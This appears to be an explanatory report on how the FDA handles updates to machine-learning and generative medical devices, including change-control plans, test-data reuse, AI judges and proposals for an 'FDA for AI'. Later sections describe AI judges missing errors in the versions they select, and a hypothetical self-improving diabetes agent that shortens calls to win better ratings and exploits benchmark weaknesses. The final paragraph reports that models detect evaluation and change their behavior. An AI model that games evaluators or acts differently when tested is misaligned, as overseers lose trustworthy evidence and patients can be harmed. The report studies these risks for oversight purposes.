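The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the total allowed chance of error among all the tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each keep the chance of any wrong approval below 5%. The stricter tests need about 1.9 times as many patients to keep the same chance of recognizing a good update. The company also has to decide in advance how many updates the correction must cover.

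### The bio-creep study

If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, the standard can decline from one trial to the next. Drug researchers encountered this problem first and call it bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied the idea to the FDA's 2019 proposal for change plans.

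In the simulations, a company proposes a new model at each time step, and a fixed rule applied to newly collected patient data determines whether it is approved. The company may propose any model, including a worse one. An update is acceptable if it improves sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other by no more than 5 points.

The table compares six rules in three situations. In the first, each proposal loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the measure that loses alternates. Each step looks like a fair trade, but after two of them the model has lost 1.25 points on both measures. In the second, the proposals improve for 15 steps and then alternate between decline and improvement. In the third, the company retrains on a growing pool of data, so its models generally get better.

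| Approval rule | Declining proposals: final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity | Improving proposals: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
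| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Testing each update against the last version produced bio-creep, with sensitivity and specificity each falling by about 7 points. Testing against the original prevented bio-creep but allowed later gains to be lost. In the second situation, this left sensitivity about 5 points lower than under the rules that also protected the gains, because a model could get much worse and still outperform a weak original.

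The two budgeted rules avoided both problems. They delivered improvements more slowly, but most of the delay came from requiring any test. When the proposals were improving, the budgeted rules' average sensitivity was about 2 points below that of the simpler tests, while approving every proposal would have added almost 10 points.

Feng and colleagues also proved that the budgeted rules limit errors if the patient population doesn't change. The first rule limits the expected number of bad approvals in a window of time, and they set this limit at 0.2 in 15 steps. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Each test uses part of the rule's budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window.

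That guarantee applies to each window, not to the life of the device, so over ten windows the limit would allow about two bad approvals. If one window covered the device's whole life, the allowance for errors would shrink until even good updates had little chance of passing. Feng and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic rule can't both control errors permanently and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts fully review the device every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

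These are simulations, and the declining proposals were designed to cause problems. A real company has reasons to prefer better models, but it might choose a cheaper or simpler one, or misjudge a model because the training data don't represent later patients.

### Reusing the test set

The 2019 rules rely on new patients, but companies would often rather reuse their existing test set because a good one is expensive to collect. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that repeated use can produce misleadingly optimistic results, and describes safe reuse as an unsolved problem for devices with change plans.

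Developers can fit a model to test images they have never seen, because they learn something about those particular patients from each test result. If they keep the changes that score well and drop the rest, the model gradually picks up quirks of the test set that don't occur in other patients.

Even a "pass" or "fail" can reveal enough about the test data for a developer to overfit a model to it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who began with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 patients and learned only whether each one passed. Whenever a change passed, the developer changed the model further in the same direction.

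With a 10% error rate for each test, at least one worse model passed in 75% of the runs. The study measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of sick from healthy patients. By the end, AUC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. Some wrong approvals came simply from running 50 tests, and the developer was deliberately exploiting the test set, so these results are close to a worst case.

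Feng and colleagues get around the problem by releasing only the pass or fail result and counting every path the developer could have taken. Each result can lead to a different next model, so 15 updates give 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% allowed error rate equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each test, a threshold few updates could meet on a small test set.

The improved methods waste less of the budget. When a version passes, its share goes to later tests. A company can also describe its retraining procedure in advance, and the tests become less strict the more closely its actual models resemble the ones that procedure would produce. This fits a change plan well, because the Modification Protocol already has to describe retraining. In a simulation with 800 test patients and mostly beneficial updates, the equal split approved about two updates and reached a final AUC of 0.75,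 while the best new method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80.

Four of the study's authors worked at the FDA, and the agency's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* lists them on a research project that began in December 2020. The agency has therefore known about the problem for years, though its guidance lets companies choose the remedy.

A more recent experiment suggests that reusing test data may do less damage in practice. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model try to improve a program that classifies forest land by proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They scored every change on the same set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. With the smaller set, the common practice of keeping the best scorer accepted about 390 updates over 30 runs, and 75 of those updates brought no improvement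 on separate data. The highest false-approval rate among the other practices was 20.7%.

The method that Sun and colleagues propose, which also releases only decisions and shares a budget over all possible histories, accepted no false updates. But its final programs gained 7.02 points, almost the same as the 7.04 gained by keeping the best scorer. The false updates evidently did little harm compared with the real improvements. This is reassuring for a company with thousands of test cases and plenty of room to improve, but less so for a medical device with a few hundred cases and a model already near its limit.

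When a company reuses the same test patients, each new update has to meet a stricter standard. In the earlier example, the retinal company's new detector correctly classified 30 of the 42 diseased patients on whom the two versions disagreed. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, with a 5% overall error rate and half of that reserved for estimating the size of the gain, it would just pass as a first update. As the tenth update on the same patients, after three approvals, it would have to classify 38 of the 42 correctly.

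Testing on new patients removes the need for this penalty, but finding them takes time, and the company must still allow for the number of tests. An easier compromise is to have an outside reading center hold the test images and return only "pass" or "fail". This limits what the engineers can learn, but the images still can't be reused forever.

### A guarantee for the life of a system

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (October 2026), Sun, Zeng and Wang showed that a guarantee can cover an unlimited number of updates if new test data are easy to obtain. Their systems are two AI agents that analyze studies and make yes-or-no decisions. One decides whether a drug product delivers the same exposure as a reference product, and the other decides whether a new app feature increases purchases. The aim is to keep the rate of false "yes" decisions at or below 5%.

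The method freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated studies in which the right answer is "no". The version may replace the current one only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. The first update gets 61% of the error budget for updates, the second 15%, the third 7% and the tenth 0.6%. Because the shares shrink with the square of the update number, they never total more than 100%. The chance of ever releasing a version with an error rate above 4.52% in those scenarios therefore stays below 0.5%.

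Sun and colleagues tested this in 20 runs, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing ten updates in each. Without any check, false "yes" rates reached 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the app analyst. The method kept them at or below 4.5%, and the agents retained 82% (drug) and 96% (app) of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with an ideal choice of updates. Drug analysts with error rates above 5% passed a fixed benchmark in 4 of the 20 runs, because some updates caused errors only in situations the benchmark didn't cover. No app analysts with error rates above 5% passed it.

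This seems to contradict the 2019 finding that error control can't last indefinitely without slowing good updates. The difference is how hard the data is to get. As the error budget for each test shrinks, the test needs more data, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the update number. Getting the extra data is easy when a computer generates it and much harder when the company has to recruit patients.

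Sun and colleagues suggest using their method for predetermined change control plans. To apply it to diagnostic images, the retinal company would need to simulate photographs with known diagnoses that resemble those of its future patients. The guarantee applies only to the simulated scenarios. In the drug example, error rates exceeded 5% in at most 24 of 690 other scenarios, and the highest was 5.8%, but if the company simulated diseased eyes poorly, the error rate could exceed 5% by much more.

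### When the standard or the patients change

All these tests also depend on the reference standard staying the same. Suppose the original retinal software detects 522 of 600 cases, or 87%. The reading center then hires stricter graders, who count another 100 borderline patients as diseased. If the software flags 40 of those, its sensitivity falls to 562 out of 700, or 80%, although the software hasn't changed. A new version that scored 83% under the stricter graders would look worse than the original's 87%, even though it is better. The company can avoid this mistake by running both versions on the same photographs with the same grading, which it can't do if it has only the old version's published score.

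The FDA says it has gaps in its knowledge of how to evaluate updates, including when the reference standard changes. The problem is worse when the device affects the standard. Feng and colleagues give the example of GRAIL's blood test for early cancer, which the company was scoring against doctors' diagnoses over the next 30 months. A positive result may lead doctors to look harder for cancer, so the test can change the diagnoses used to judge it.

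Routine use can also distort the data for testing updates. Suppose a clinic's records list a patient as healthy whenever the software clears them. Of 100 patients with the disease, the software finds 87, so the records list the other 13 as healthy. If the company makes a test set from these records, the current version finds 100% of the recorded cases. A retrained version that finds the same 87 and 5 of the other 13 also scores 100%, but those 5 count as false alarms. The better version therefore looks worse, and the company may reject it.

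To prevent this, experts who can't see the software's results have to examine a random sample of the patients it cleared. The blinding matters because, in one mammography study, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved even experienced radiologists' accuracy.

The mix of patients can change too. In the last of the 2019 simulations, different models were better at different times as conditions changed. The budgeted rule approved updates that performed well when tested but poorly later. Average sensitivity under this rule was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

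Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addressed this by letting the software abstain when none of its versions is reliable enough. The approval rule uses new data to adjust how readily it accepts updates. If the population changes gradually, the average harm from errors and abstentions stays below the harm from always abstaining plus a small margin.

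For retinal screening, abstaining could mean referring the patient to an eye doctor, as clinics should already do when a photograph is unreadable. A device that abstained too often would be safe but not very useful. The method also requires a correct diagnosis for each patient in a new sample at every step, so it doesn't avoid the expense of grading.

Companies must also choose a measure that would reveal the change. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) constructs an example in which a model's AUC stays near 0.83 for a year while the average gap between its predicted risks and the true ones grows from 2 to 12 percentage points. The model still ranks patients in about the right order, but a fixed cut-off may now flag far too many or too few of them.

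### AI judges that choose the update

Some companies now use a second AI model to grade the first. These AI judges mostly score written output, such as the notes an AI "scribe" drafts from a doctor's conversation with a patient, because clinicians can't read millions of notes. In the November perspective article *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge becomes part of the treatment once its scores decide which version goes into use. Choosing the highest-scoring version favors versions whose errors the judge overlooks.

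For example, a scribe might leave out that the doctor told a patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. In one study the article cites, eight AI judge designs were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. If the company keeps the version such a judge scores highest, notes could lose more warnings while their scores improve. This can happen without retraining, because trying many sets of instructions and keeping the set that scores best has the same effect.

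The judge can also change. In an audit of three commercial scribes, a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An update to the judge's underlying model could shift its scores even if the scribe stayed the same. Re-scoring a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded can reveal such a change. Clinicians also need to review recent notes, since the fixed set may no longer represent current patients.

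Abou Mrad and colleagues propose an independent clinical test for every update that a judge selects. The company would compare the new version with the one it replaces, using sealed cases that played no part in development. The assessors would have no role in building the judge or choosing the update. They also wouldn't know which version produced each output or how the judge scored it. The company would set the acceptance criteria or non-inferiority margin beforehand and check separately for harms and for failures in particular groups of patients. For an update under a change plan, the company would document this evaluation under the Modification Protocol.

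The amount of evidence needed would depend on the risk. A blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release might be enough for a narrow change that the company could easily reverse. A broad, risky change would need a study in clinics. A second AI judge from another developer wouldn't replace any of this, because both judges can miss the same errors. In one study, new instructions cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one AI judge and 13.1 when scored by another, while correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

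The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether it is practical, and much of the evidence behind it comes from written notes and answers rather than diagnostic images. If each update is compared only with the version it replaces, using a non-inferiority margin, performance can still decline gradually, as Feng and colleagues found in 2019. To address this, the independent assessors would also need to grade the original version's output.

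## Does the approach work for generative and agentic medical AI?

A retinal program answers one question about one kind of image. Generative AI produces new text, speech or images, and users can ask it almost anything. An agentic system also carries out tasks in several steps, for example by reading a patient's record, phoning the patient and ordering a test. A hypothetical agent might phone people with type 2 diabetes between visits, ask about their blood sugar, answer their questions and recommend an insulin dose.

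The agent's main task is insulin, but a caller may mention chest pain, a pregnancy or a new rash. Nobody can list every problem callers might raise, so the company can't measure sensitivity and specificity for the full set. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that generative systems can also respond differently to similar inputs. Such a model isn't strictly locked, even when nobody has changed the software. If the agent gives unsafe advice on a particular question in one of every 50 calls, a single test will probably miss it, and even 50 tests have only a 64% chance of revealing the problem.

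Scoring the replies is harder too. A reading center can determine whether a retina shows more than mild disease, but two good doctors may give the same caller different advice. Graders also have to look for errors that a yes-or-no device can't make. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, summarizing the FDA's concerns, gives the example of software that summarizes a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody discussed.

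A device maker may not control when its product changes, because many generative products run on a foundation model built by another company. When that company updates the model, the device can change too.

### A discussion paper that sets no policy

The FDA's main document on these problems is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, doesn't propose changing how the agency regulates these devices, and doesn't describe the evidence it will expect in future applications. The agency also left open whether its current legal authority covers the ideas in the paper.

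The FDA asked 26 questions and took comments until October 19. Patients, providers and device companies filed hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington, a law firm, warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. The 2019 discussion paper on change plans took more than five years to become final guidance, although the FDA authorized a first plan within ten months of the paper.

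### The risk grid

The FDA suggests judging each function of a device on two scales. One runs from providing information that doesn't direct anyone to act, to providing information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting without supervision. The other measures how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), which quotes the FDA's paper at length, includes the following examples. A heart-disease risk score doesn't direct action. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy carries little risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries much more, though both only provide information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for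 a stroke.

The FDA would judge an output by what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less directive. Advice to patients may rank higher than the same advice to doctors because patients can't easily check it. The agency would also assess whole conversations, since one can drift from general information into telling someone what to do. Sending every caller to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

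On this grid, a system's autonomy depends mostly on how far it acts. IDx-DR diagnoses without a clinician but then only recommends an eye appointment or another test in a year, so its output would presumably rank as information that directs action. The hypothetical diabetes agent would rank at least as high, and higher if it changed the insulin prescription itself.

A company can't yet tell from the grid what it has to do. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't specified the evidence it would want for each part of the grid, or explained how the grid relates to the three device classes. The grid also doesn't establish which generative products are devices.

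The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, made similar criticisms in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place the same product differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber's members include device makers and foundation-model suppliers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but clear criteria would help reviewers too.

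The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. It would rather judge risk by how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person checks the output first. This is close to the position of the FDA, which ranks patient-facing advice as higher risk because such a check is often missing.

### Competency tests modeled on medical training

Medical schools and licensing boards test doctors on a sample of knowledge and skills rather than every case they might meet, supervise them with real patients, and continue to assess them in practice. The FDA suggests a similar sequence for generative devices, starting with large numbers of tests outside the clinic, which it calls benchmarking. The company would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, because the instructions, tools and safeguards it adds may change how the foundation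 model behaves.

The FDA lists ten elements to test, and a company would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The table groups these elements and adds possible tests for the invented diabetes agent.

| Group | What the elements cover | Possible test for the diabetes agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within its role, admitting uncertainty | A caller with dangerously low blood sugar insists that nothing is wrong |
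| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | A caller reads out a blood sugar level in a different unit |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers across repeated runs and wordings, equal performance across groups | Callers with different accents ask the same question |
| Agentic conduct | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, asking a person before an irreversible step | The records system returns an old prescription |

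The next step is to confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. Run the device on stored data from real patients.
2. Run it alongside ordinary care, with its outputs hidden from staff.
3. Test it on actors playing patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Study it prospectively in patients, sometimes in a randomized trial.

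Not every device would need the last of these.

Where there is no single right answer, the company could compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. About half of clinicians do better than the median, so a device that only matches it would be a loss for many patients who already have a good doctor. It could still be a large gain for someone who would otherwise get no advice.

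Average performance can also hide rare, dangerous mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that its agent misses fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 simulated emergency calls without a miss. No hospital could supply that many real emergencies for one study, which is a good reason for high-volume simulated testing. But the result holds only for emergencies like the simulated ones.

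The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general, humanlike ability. The Chamber would have companies test devices on defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the FDA's elements include both tasks. Still, a model may pass a dosing exam and then fail on a slightly unusual case, whereas a doctor who passes has usually also learned to notice an absurd reading. A device can also repeat its error at every clinic that uses it, not just in one practice as a doctor would.

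The FDA acknowledges problems with public test sets. A foundation model may have been trained on the questions, the best models may all score near the top, and the questions may not resemble real patients. Innolitics favors shared tests because reviewers could compare scores between products. To stay useful, a shared test would have to be kept secret and renewed, a substantial task for an agency that has been losing staff.

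### When the supplier changes the model

The usual rules on changes assume the manufacturer decides when to change its product. Suppose the diabetes company rents its foundation model over the internet, and the supplier replaces the model overnight. The company may now be unknowingly selling a significantly changed device that nobody has tested.

The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls would let manufacturers detect such updates and respond to them. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and keep each version available for a fixed time. The company could also rerun a standard set of test calls every night. Innolitics proposed nightly tests to the FDA in 2024 to catch unannounced changes. They should detect a large change quickly, but patients who called before the test ran would already have used the new version.

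Keeping the old version only delays the problem, because suppliers eventually retire their models and the company then has to switch on the supplier's schedule. In the discussion paper, the FDA suggests retesting a changed device on the capabilities tested before its authorization, and names a PCCP as one way to arrange this.

This re-benchmarking must score each capability separately, because a new foundation model can improve on average while getting worse at recognizing emergencies. But separate tests make it harder for an acceptable update to pass. If the update has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 90% requires about a 99% chance of passing each test, which takes roughly 1.75 times as many test cases. The company might prefer to combine the scores, but then better communication could offset more missed emergencies.

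The company may also know little about what changed. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary "master files", in which a supplier would confidentially give the agency information about its model. The files could include the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in health care and a commitment to give notice of updates. A device maker could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to how a capsule maker can give the FDA its formula without revealing it to the drug company.

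A master file wouldn't authorize the model for any use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device works. Suppliers wouldn't have to file one, and the FDA recognizes that they have little incentive to disclose this information. It asks what would make the files useful. Device makers could create an incentive by choosing suppliers that file, but a supplier with many other customers may not care much about losing a few medical ones.

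### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The agency also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of this monitoring.

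In an article, Innolitics strongly supports relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells help with these tests, and the article's author had been urging the FDA to adopt the same approach since 2024. The argument is still reasonable for software that changes often, because a long study of a version that clinics will use for three months has limited value.

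The drawback is that failures affect patients before reviewers detect them. Suppose the diabetes agent handles 1,000 calls a day, 10 of them from people with an emergency, and an update raises the share of emergencies it misses from 2% to 6%. If clinicians review 100 random calls a day, they see about one emergency a day. After 100 days, they would expect to have found six misses instead of two, which is barely enough to rule out chance. By then the agent would have missed about 60 emergencies across all calls, 40 more than the old version would have.

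Repeating a benchmark with 1,000 simulated emergencies would be much faster. The new version would miss about 60 and the old one about 20, so the company would see the decline at once, provided the simulated calls resembled the ones the agent was getting wrong. A supervisory agent could help catch errors the benchmark didn't cover. If it flagged every real emergency for clinicians to review, they could reach the same 100 cases in ten days, after about six misses. But a supervisor built on the same foundation model might miss the same emergencies as the first agent, and AI judges have already shown similar weaknesses in grading clinical notes.

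Accepting more uncertainty therefore makes most sense at the low end of the FDA's grid, where errors do little harm and the company can correct them. It makes little sense for stroke treatment, where one wrong action can kill a patient before anyone reviews the record.

Somebody also has to make sure the monitoring happens. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but said vendors don't always keep their products working well. After authorization, a company earning money from a product has less reason to look for evidence against it. The FDA could counter this by setting deadlines for results and limiting the number of patients until it has seen those results.

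### What generative devices may already do

A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but no generative ones. At least one device, UpDoc's diabetes software, appears to be an exception. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, after an 85-day review, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026). UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc calls the software the first device with large language models that patients use directly.

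The two claims probably differ over what counts as a generative device. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a language model that talks to the patient while a fixed, rule-based protocol determines the treatment. The department may exclude such a product because the model doesn't produce the medical recommendation, though its spokesperson didn't give that explanation. Under either definition, there is no sign that the FDA has authorized a device in which a generative model makes treatment decisions by itself.

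Several companies' products have a breakthrough designation, as IDx-DR did, but the designation doesn't permit their sale. Cognita has one for a model that assesses chest X-rays and helps to report them. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, cites preliminary data in which the model made interpretation 18% more efficient, but this figure doesn't show how many findings the model misses.

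Under the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, the FDA lets some generative devices treat patients before authorization while companies collect data from real use. One participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking therapy, by phone. Innolitics identifies the product as Unpacked and says the data will support a later 510(k) or De Novo application.

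Innolitics infers that the FDA considers the existing evidence good enough to put Unpacked on the market. That may be right, but admitting a device to the pilot doesn't mean the FDA has found it safe and effective. The pilot relies on enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA chooses not to enforce a requirement that still exists. It is in effect a small test of an idea the FDA raises in its discussion paper, that monitoring after sale could replace some of the evidence gathered before sale. The FDA can stop the test if the results are poor, but by then people will have relied on the product for their mental health care.

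Many other products never reach the FDA. In 2024, Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative feature that offers personal wellness advice, and said the feature needed no submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, another lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, said most companies were staying just outside the regulated area because nobody wanted to be the "guinea pig". General chatbots also fall outside FDA review, even when people use them for therapy. A demanding process for medical agents could therefore push some patients toward products that nobody has tested as medical devices, which supports both a workable process and wider oversight.

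### Responsibility and legal authority

Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association took much the same view of liability for autonomous AI in 2019.

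The argument is persuasive for errors inside the software, since a family doctor can't run thousands of test calls. But generative products often have two developers. A supplier's update could make the diabetes agent that a device company sells miss more emergencies. The FDA makes the device company responsible for evaluating the finished product, so patients and clinics know whom to hold accountable. The company then needs a contract that entitles it to information and compensation from its supplier, which a start-up may not have the bargaining power to get.

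Clinics would keep some responsibility too, since they choose which patients the agent calls and who responds when it reports an emergency. Owens argues that institutions should vet these tools and use them responsibly. Large academic hospitals already do, but a small rural practice probably can't.

Legal authority is a harder problem, and the FDA deliberately left it out of its paper. The agency authorizes devices, while state boards license doctors. A system that interviews patients, reaches a diagnosis and prescribes treatment does work that has needed a license. According to Innolitics, the FDA drew partly on a licensing framework for clinical AI that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in 2026, which it adapted to device law. Using the methods of a licensing exam doesn't give the FDA the power to license. The agency can probably require competency tests as evidence about a particular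 device, but its legal authority would be weaker if it tried to certify a system for medical practice in general.

The Chamber makes a narrower legal objection that a device's place on the new grid shouldn't decide its class, whether it has a predicate or which route it must take, because the law already determines these. The FDA can avoid most of this objection by using the grid only to decide how much evidence to ask for. It has less room to accept monitoring in exchange for less evidence, because it must still find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before it grants a De Novo or approves a PMA. Monitoring can reduce the remaining uncertainty, but it can't replace that finding unless Congress changes the law. The precertification pilot ran into a similar limit.

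### Can a change plan cover an agent that improves itself?

A predetermined change control plan seems well suited to an agent that improves itself. An Innolitics author has described such a plan as a form of software development in which the FDA approves the tests in advance. On this view, the agent can look for improvements by any method, as long as every new version passes the tests. Sun and colleagues suggested a similar use for their method of testing an unlimited series of updates.

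The FDA wants a plan to list specific changes, but a change can be specific enough if the company describes which part of the software may change, how, and with what expected result. The FDA already accepts plans for retraining, even though nobody knows beforehand what the retrained network's weights will be. So not knowing exactly what a self-improving agent will change doesn't by itself rule out a plan for it.

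Verification is the more serious difficulty. A retinal detector affects patients almost entirely through one yes-or-no answer, so testing that answer covers most of what retraining could damage. An agent can affect them in many more ways. Suppose the diabetes agent rewrites its instructions to ask fewer questions because shorter calls get better ratings. Every dose it recommends may still be correct for the information it has, but calls now end before callers mention their chest pain. A test would catch this only if the company had thought to simulate callers who raise a problem late in the conversation.

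The table applies the FDA's general tests to five possible changes. The last column is an inference, since the FDA hasn't published a decision on any of these changes.

| Change to the diabetes agent | Can the company describe and test it beforehand? | Could a plan include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording for a fixed set of questions | Yes, with simulated calls and a sample of real ones | Probably |
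| A new version of the supplier's model | Partly, because the supplier decides what changes | Perhaps, if fixed rules still set the dose |
| Instructions that the agent rewrites every night | Only if the plan limits what it may rewrite | Only within narrow limits |
| Permission to change prescriptions without a doctor | Yes, but removing the doctor adds a new risk | Probably not |
| Advice on blood pressure as well as diabetes | Yes, but with different tests for a new purpose | No |

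A design like UpDoc's makes the second and third changes easier to control. If fixed rules calculate the dose, a change to the language model can't alter the calculation. The model can still record a spoken reading incorrectly or discourage a patient from reporting a symptom, so the company needs to test the conversation, but it has fewer possible failures to anticipate. However, the agent can't improve the treatment itself, which many developers hope these systems will eventually do.

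An agent might also produce a new version every night, but clinicians can't review a fresh set of cases that often. Nightly releases would have to depend on automated benchmarks, probably with an AI judge, and the agent would have hundreds of chances a year to exploit the benchmarks' weaknesses. The company could instead collect the agent's proposals for a few months, choose one version and test it on sealed cases with independent clinicians. That would fit a change plan fairly well, though the agent would then be helping the company's engineers with ordinary updates instead of updating itself.

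The FDA seems aware of the gap, since Digital Health Insights reports that one of the agency's questions is what should happen if a company can't fully specify the scope of future changes. One possible answer is to define what the agent may do and require the full set of competency tests after each change, without listing the changes in advance. The FDA might be able to accept that under its current powers, because the demand for specific changes comes mainly from its guidance. An agent cleared through a 510(k) would still have to keep its original intended use, so if it taught itself to manage blood pressure, the company would need a new submission before offering that service.

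## Could approval of future changes in advance govern AI outside medicine?

A company that sells a diabetes agent can tell the FDA what the agent is for, but the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't, because people use the same model to write code, draft contracts and ask about chemistry. Several groups have still proposed FDA-style regulation for these models. They have debated whether a regulator should approve a model before release much more than which later changes the approval should cover.

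### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an FDA-like regime for AI that companies deploy on a large scale. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made an early detailed case for the idea. It proposed licensing foundation models, so that developers would have to show a model was safe before selling it. It also listed things a regulator must consider besides the model, including where people use it, how competent they are and whether they can avoid it. The developer of a foundation model often knows none of these, because other companies build the products that use it.

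The AI Now Institute (2024), a US research group, studied the same question and was more doubtful. Its January summary concluded that the FDA's approach translates most directly to finished applications, where it is easiest to check that a product is safe and works, and that applying it to foundation models raises "potentially intractable challenges". In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as minimum experiments plus a government license that depends at least partly on them. They argue that AI and its risks would require changing some parts of the FDA's traditional practice.

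The idea has since moved closer to government. In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute urged the UK to bring AI into line with aviation and pharmaceuticals (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025). In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that officials were studying an order under which companies would release some models only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Other officials wanted the government to see new models before release but not to block them (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

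The order that President Trump signed on June 2 is much closer to what those other officials wanted. Giving the government early access to models is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it is not intended to create mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Agencies will develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and developers may give the government access 30 days before a planned release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Calls for something stronger have continued, and Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants an FDA-style approval system.

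### What the FDA has that a general regulator would lack

An FDA change plan depends on a stated use, a measurable outcome, limits on changes, a regulator that can refuse approval, and penalties for exceeding those limits. General-purpose models lack most of these, for more than one reason.

The stated use is the hardest to supply. A developer can list forbidden uses, but these often depend on the same abilities that make the model useful. For example, a model that can find a security flaw helps both a programmer who wants to fix it and a thief who wants to exploit it. A regulator could avoid the problem by approving applications instead of models, as AI Now's conclusion suggests.

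The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule on predetermined changes for high-risk uses such as hiring. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants could describe a planned retraining in its first assessment. But for hiring software the maker carries out that assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree to the plan. It is also hard to measure how well the program works, because an employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, just as a clinic never learns about the patients its software wrongly cleared.

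A general-purpose model has no single outcome to measure. A regulator could test for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, but the results may not hold outside the test. A retinal detector can't tell a test photograph from one taken in a clinic, but Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior.

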